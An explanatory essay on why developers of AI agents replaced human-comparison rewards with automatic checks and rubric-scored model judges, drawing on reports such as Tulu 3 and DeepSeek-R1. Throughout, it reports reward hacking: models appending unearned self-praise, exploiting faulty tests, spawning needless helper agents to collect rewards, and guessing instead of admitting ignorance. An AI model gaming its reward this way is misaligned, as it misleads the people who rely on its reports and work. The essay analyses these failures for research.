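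Here $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong kind of product, and the price term is 1 if the price is within the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a machine-washable blue cotton shirt for under $30. An agent that buys a $25 blue cotton shirt that needs dry cleaning has matched the colour, the price and one of the two attributes (cotton), so it scores 3/4.

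WebGPT's developers turned to human comparisons because no list of attributes can settle whether an explanation like WebGPT's is good. Researchers whose tasks could be checked used those checks as the reward. Agent developers as a group therefore never moved from one kind of reward to the other, and WebGPT looks more like an exception than a starting point.

However, this precedent does not explain why the earlier researchers preferred checks. Yao and colleagues wrote that other environments were hard to scale up because people had to supply the data or the feedback, which is an argument about cost. Commercial agents seem to draw more on another line of work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the company's research agent learned to use a browser and run Python code through the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, its first reasoning model. The decision that shaped today's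 agents may therefore have been how to reward answers to mathematics and programming problems.

### The reasons developers gave

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The method keeps most of the process used to train on human comparisons but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The roughly 30,000 training prompts came from school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The researchers chose these areas because answers there are fairly easy to verify, and left more complex checks for later.

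The researchers also tried adding a reward model's scores to the check. On school mathematics, the check alone worked better, and the added scores seemed to make results noisier. Training against a reward model also took more computing, about 28 hours on two machines compared with 4 hours on one machine for direct preference optimisation, so they used the latter for most of their preference training.

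*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length. A first version, R1-Zero, earned rewards for correct final answers, for code that passed its test cases and for using the required format. It produced 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all. DeepSeek says it didn't use neural reward models on these tasks because models in training learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process.

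DeepSeek's training for ordinary conversation supports the first reason. The final model also had to be helpful in conversation, and the company had no rule for judging that, so it used a reward model. It limited the reward model to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because longer use could lead to exploitation. The stage as a whole raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers its replies, from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek limited the method even though it seemed to be working, so the company probably did believe that longer use would cause problems.

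However, DeepSeek's experience is weak evidence about human raters, because its reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of replies labelled by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also argues that human-written reasoning limits a model's performance, but this concerns demonstrations for the model to copy, and a person may still recognise the best solution to a problem without being able to write it.

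Reasons like these are convincing because the developers who made the choice gave them and backed them with an experiment or a matching decision. Other explanations look more like rationalisations after the fact. *K2-Think* (2025) justifies RLVR as a way to avoid some of the complexity and cost of training on human preferences. By then the method was well established, and the developers could use an existing collection of nearly 92,000 checkable prompts, so their reason better explains why developers would keep using RLVR than why they first adopted it.

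Alibaba's *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), which presents a library of training software, makes the stronger claim that the large number of annotated samples needed to train on human feedback has prevented its widespread adoption. The paper's introduction, however, credits human feedback with pioneering the successful use of reinforcement learning in language models. For agents, the paper lists different obstacles: slow environments, the difficulty of getting reward feedback for actions, and the complex interaction between environment and model.

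For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced its conventional reward models with a model that judges work against rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the labour of annotation as a reason for the change, and reports better performance from only a small set of human annotations.

Where these developers explain their choice, they cite ease of checking, exploitation of the reward, the computing required and the work of annotation, but not raters' mistakes on long trajectories. This omission is only weak evidence that such mistakes were unimportant, because *Tulu 3* and R1-Zero dealt with single answers, for which the question hardly arose.

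### How training exploits a reward model

Since exploitation is the reason that DeepSeek backed most clearly with its own conduct, its mechanism matters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual training objective, which for a single prompt $x$ is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

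The first term is the average score of the model's answers $y$. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour $\pi$ moves away from its starting behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty exists because a model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The objective is highest when each answer's probability equals its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\tau)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

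Suppose that when the reward model is new, one answer in 1,000 ends with a useless paragraph on how well it has met the request. Suppose also that the reward model overvalues this paragraph by 3 points and that all answers otherwise score the same. With $\tau = 1$, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^3$, or about 20, so the paragraph appears in 2% of answers. With $\tau = 0.3$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the paragraph appears in 96% of answers.

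*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that learned creative writing from human preferences append long justifications of how well the text meets the user's requirements, even when it does not.

Such a result could have two causes. If raters would see through the paragraph, the reward model is at fault, and fresh comparisons of the new answers should correct it. Christiano and colleagues made this possible by collecting comparisons throughout training. If raters like the paragraph too, fresh comparisons will only reinforce the mistake. A report that a model exploited its reward model therefore doesn't establish that people could not judge the work unless people also rated the exploited outputs.

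Checks have the same weakness. If a faulty test passes one wrong solution in 1,000, the same arithmetic makes that solution common. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls exploitation of the reward the common failure when developers train research and coding agents with reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* also reports that models that moved further from their starting point typically had lower average scores, even though a check supplied the reward. Exploitation can explain why developers distrust reward models, but it explains why they prefer checks only if holes in a check are easier to find and close. That seems plausible for a short program that someone can read, but less so for a large environment with many ways to reach the same final state.

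### Human judgement as a ceiling

In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more broadly against rewards in which a person scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A rater who only reads cake recipes rewards the ones that look good and marks down a strange recipe even if it would make a better cake. Training then steers the agent away from that recipe. They conclude that such an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer rewards *grounded* in the environment, such as an exam result, a heart rate or a person's report of how the cake tasted.

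This is a different complaint from unreliability. Raters could agree perfectly and follow every instruction, and the ceiling would still be there.

The essay is best read as a general defence of a change already under way. It appeared in April 2025, after *Tulu 3*, R1 and OpenAI's research agent, so it cannot have prompted those choices. Both authors had long favoured learning from experience, though, and Silver had led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, board-game programs whose reward came from winning.

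One reply is that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Christiano and colleagues' raters could tell which clip looked more like a backflip, although nobody had a formula for one. Any ceiling that raters impose is set by what they can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. Silver and Sutton's own example also includes a human judge, the person who tastes the cake. Their argument is more a case against judging work before its results are known than against using human judges. Shoppers lowered their ratings of a chatbot after learning what they had really bought, which supports the case against judging early.

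Checks can impose ceilings as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, examines tasks that an agent failed in all four attempts. Some of these tasks were hard. In one materials science task, every attempt divided by 1,000 to convert a unit when it should have multiplied. In other cases, the check was wrong. If the reference solution and the check derive the answer in the same way, they can share the task author's mistake, so the reference solution passes and every correct answer earns zero. These mistakes were the leading cause of false zero scores. The developers now trust a low score only after an independent check has substituted the expected answer into the original problem.

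Researchers also dispute whether rewards from checks teach models anything new. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. In several studies, the original model nearly or fully caught up with the trained one when both had the same number of attempts at each problem, which suggests that training had mostly taught the model to pick out solutions it could already find. In other studies, models trained for longer found solutions that the original model did not reach however often it tried. These results come mainly from open-weight models of 2025 or earlier, so they do not settle how far the approach can go.

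### Four kinds of task

Long coding tasks are a poor test of whether developers changed the reward because raters could not keep up, though they are the example people usually have in mind. Raters struggle with these tasks, but a check also exists, and either condition would lead developers to the same reward. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing long coding tasks with work where only one of the conditions holds.

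| Kind of task | Can raters judge it? | Does a check exist? | Main reward now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics | Yes | Yes | Check of the final answer |
| Conversational style | Yes | No | Preferences and rubrics, increasingly scored by models |
| Long coding tasks | With difficulty | Yes | Tests, with model judges for other qualities |
| Long research reports | With difficulty | No | Rubrics scored by models |

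Short mathematics problems are the clearest case in which raters' limits gave developers no reason to replace them, because anyone with an answer key can mark a school problem in seconds. Yet mathematics was among the first areas where *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeek-R1* used automatic checks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also describes rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks with verifiable solutions. The ease of automatic checking would explain this choice, and so would the risk of models exploiting a learned reward, which DeepSeek cited for these tasks.

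Developers even chose which mathematics to teach models partly by what they could easily check. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that the field has moved towards problems with short, simple answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, because such problems are convenient and help avoid wrong rewards. When the researchers removed the list of options from graduate-level questions whose answers were expressions such as equations or matrices, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9 and that of an open model, Qwen3-235B, from 69.3 to 55.6. The usual rule-based checker is also less reliable for such expressions than for numbers, because people can write the same expression in many ways. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which the checker and o3 disagreed about whether an answer was correct, and o3 was right in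 94% of them. The sample leaves out cases where the two agreed, so it doesn't give the checker's overall error rate.

People can readily say which of two replies they prefer for conversational style, but no program can make that judgment for them. *Tulu 3* tuned its models on preferences before it applied any automatic check, and DeepSeek used a reward model for R1. By 2026, both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had models scoring this kind of work against written criteria. Preferences survived where no automatic check existed, as we would expect if developers changed the reward because checks were easy to run. But human verdicts on individual replies lost ground here too. Since people judge these replies well, the change can be explained by models exploiting the reward and by the labour of annotation, but not by raters' limits.

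For long coding tasks, the timing is a further clue to why developers changed the reward. At the time of R1, DeepSeek had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much for software engineering, because the available check took too long to run on each attempt and slowed training. It planned to run evaluations in parallel with training, or to keep only the good solutions and train on those, and did not propose using human raters instead. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) described codex-1, a version of o3 that had learned through reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they passed. Judging code had not become easier for raters in those few months. However, the two companies are different, and OpenAI may have had faster environments for some time.

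Research reports have no automatic check, and human raters can't easily judge them because verifying one can mean retracing dozens of searches. Some developers have therefore trained on other rewards. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by the company StepFun, argues that existing work concentrates on search questions with known answers, which often fall short of the open-ended research that users want. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) describes a mixture of tasks with known answers and open-ended tasks with rubrics, all graded by a model that reasons before it gives a verdict. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) rewards single steps, such as planning, retrieval and the decision to stop, and separately scores the finished report. Its criteria for writing include relevance, depth and novelty. The decision to stop earns 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so that step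 can be checked automatically even though the whole task can't.

In these cases, the choice of reward clearly depends on whether a check exists, and depends little on whether raters can judge the work. Developers use checks for short mathematics as well as long coding tasks, and they use models with rubrics for style as well as research reports. This evidence suggests that the availability of easy-to-run checks mainly determined the reward, and that exploitation and annotation costs help explain what happened to work without a check.

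Four cases are limited evidence, however. Checkable tasks usually have well-defined answers, which also make them easier for people to judge, so the two conditions are not independent. Cost also depends partly on raters' difficulties, which make each verdict more expensive. Developers may also have tried human comparisons on long trajectories and found the resulting reward too poor to use, but outsiders could not tell this from the choice of reward alone.

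### Rewards for work without a check

The rewards that replaced human verdicts on open-ended work still depend on human preferences, but less directly. Conventional reward models are called *scalar* because they output only a number. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score, so it can work through a difficult answer or apply a rubric point by point. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that scalar models are easier to exploit because they do not reason before scoring. In their experiments, a reasoning judge gave better results than a scalar reward model or a rule-based check, both on mathematics and physics problems and on instructions with no single right answer.

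Jia and colleagues at Alibaba used human preferences to train such a judge. They began with about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of which concerned writing, and kept around 10,000 writing pairs in which one text was clearly better. The judge read two texts, wrote a critique and scored both. Its reward was 1 if it scored the preferred text higher and −1 if it scored it lower, so software could check its verdict against the recorded preference. To train the writing model, they then had the judge compare each new text with another that the same model had written for the same prompt.

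The resulting model resisted exploitation better than one trained with a scalar reward model. But Jia and colleagues kept only the clear cases, which removed the close calls on which raters are least reliable. A judge has to make these calls once most of a model's texts are good. Model judges also have biases. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce training examples for the judge, it scored the text it read first higher about 60% of the time. They kept an example only if the verdict was correct whichever text came first.

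DeepSeek went further in its 2026 model, where the network that does the work also judges it, and training improves both abilities together. The company reports that this makes scoring highly robust and needs few human annotations. But the agent and its judge also have the same knowledge, so the judge could share the agent's misunderstanding and give bad work a good score, the same problem as the shared mistakes in *K2-Horizon*'s checks. *Reward Engine* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to open-ended agents that use tools. It tests a reward against counterexamples before training starts, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases, and then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use.

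Developers also use preferences alongside verified rewards on tasks that can be checked. Moonshot AI adds generative reward models to verified rewards for coding, search and other agents, to score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of what the agent produces. It uses several rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. OpenAI wanted codex-1 to match human style and people's preferences about pull requests as well as pass tests. Developers had good reason to want this, because maintainers often reject patches that pass tests.

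A check can also encourage habits that people dislike. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance. Tu and colleagues compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason left only 63. On the questions that both attempted, both were about 17% accurate. A third version, trained only on worked examples of reasoning, left 76 unanswered, so the reward was not the sole cause. Still, a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness would not correct the habit. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a confident mistake, and that decision again depends on human preference.

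### What public documents leave out

Most of the published reasons come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Meta and academic groups, because they publish more than the leading American companies. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they trained them. OpenAI has said more about the rewards it used for its agents than about why it chose them. For instance, it aimed to match people's preferences about pull requests, which it could have pursued with human comparisons, a reward model or a rubric.

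Even a detailed report may omit what others need to reproduce the work. Moonshot AI trained an agent to divide work among several helper agents, and rewarded it for the result, for real gains in speed and for having every helper finish. The company reduced the last two rewards to zero during training so that the agent could not keep earning them by starting needless helpers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the clearest published example of its kind, but says the company disclosed too little about its data, optimiser and comparison experiments for others to reproduce it. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes a similar complaint about the field, saying that reviewers often cannot audit the reward function.

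Developers also write these reports after training has succeeded, and they have little reason to describe what they abandoned. A company might have paid experts to compare thousands of long trajectories, trained a reward model on the results and found that the agent learned nothing useful from it. That failure would be the best evidence that raters' limits drove the change, but it is also what a company is least likely to publish. Another company might be using such comparisons successfully and keeping that secret to protect an advantage.
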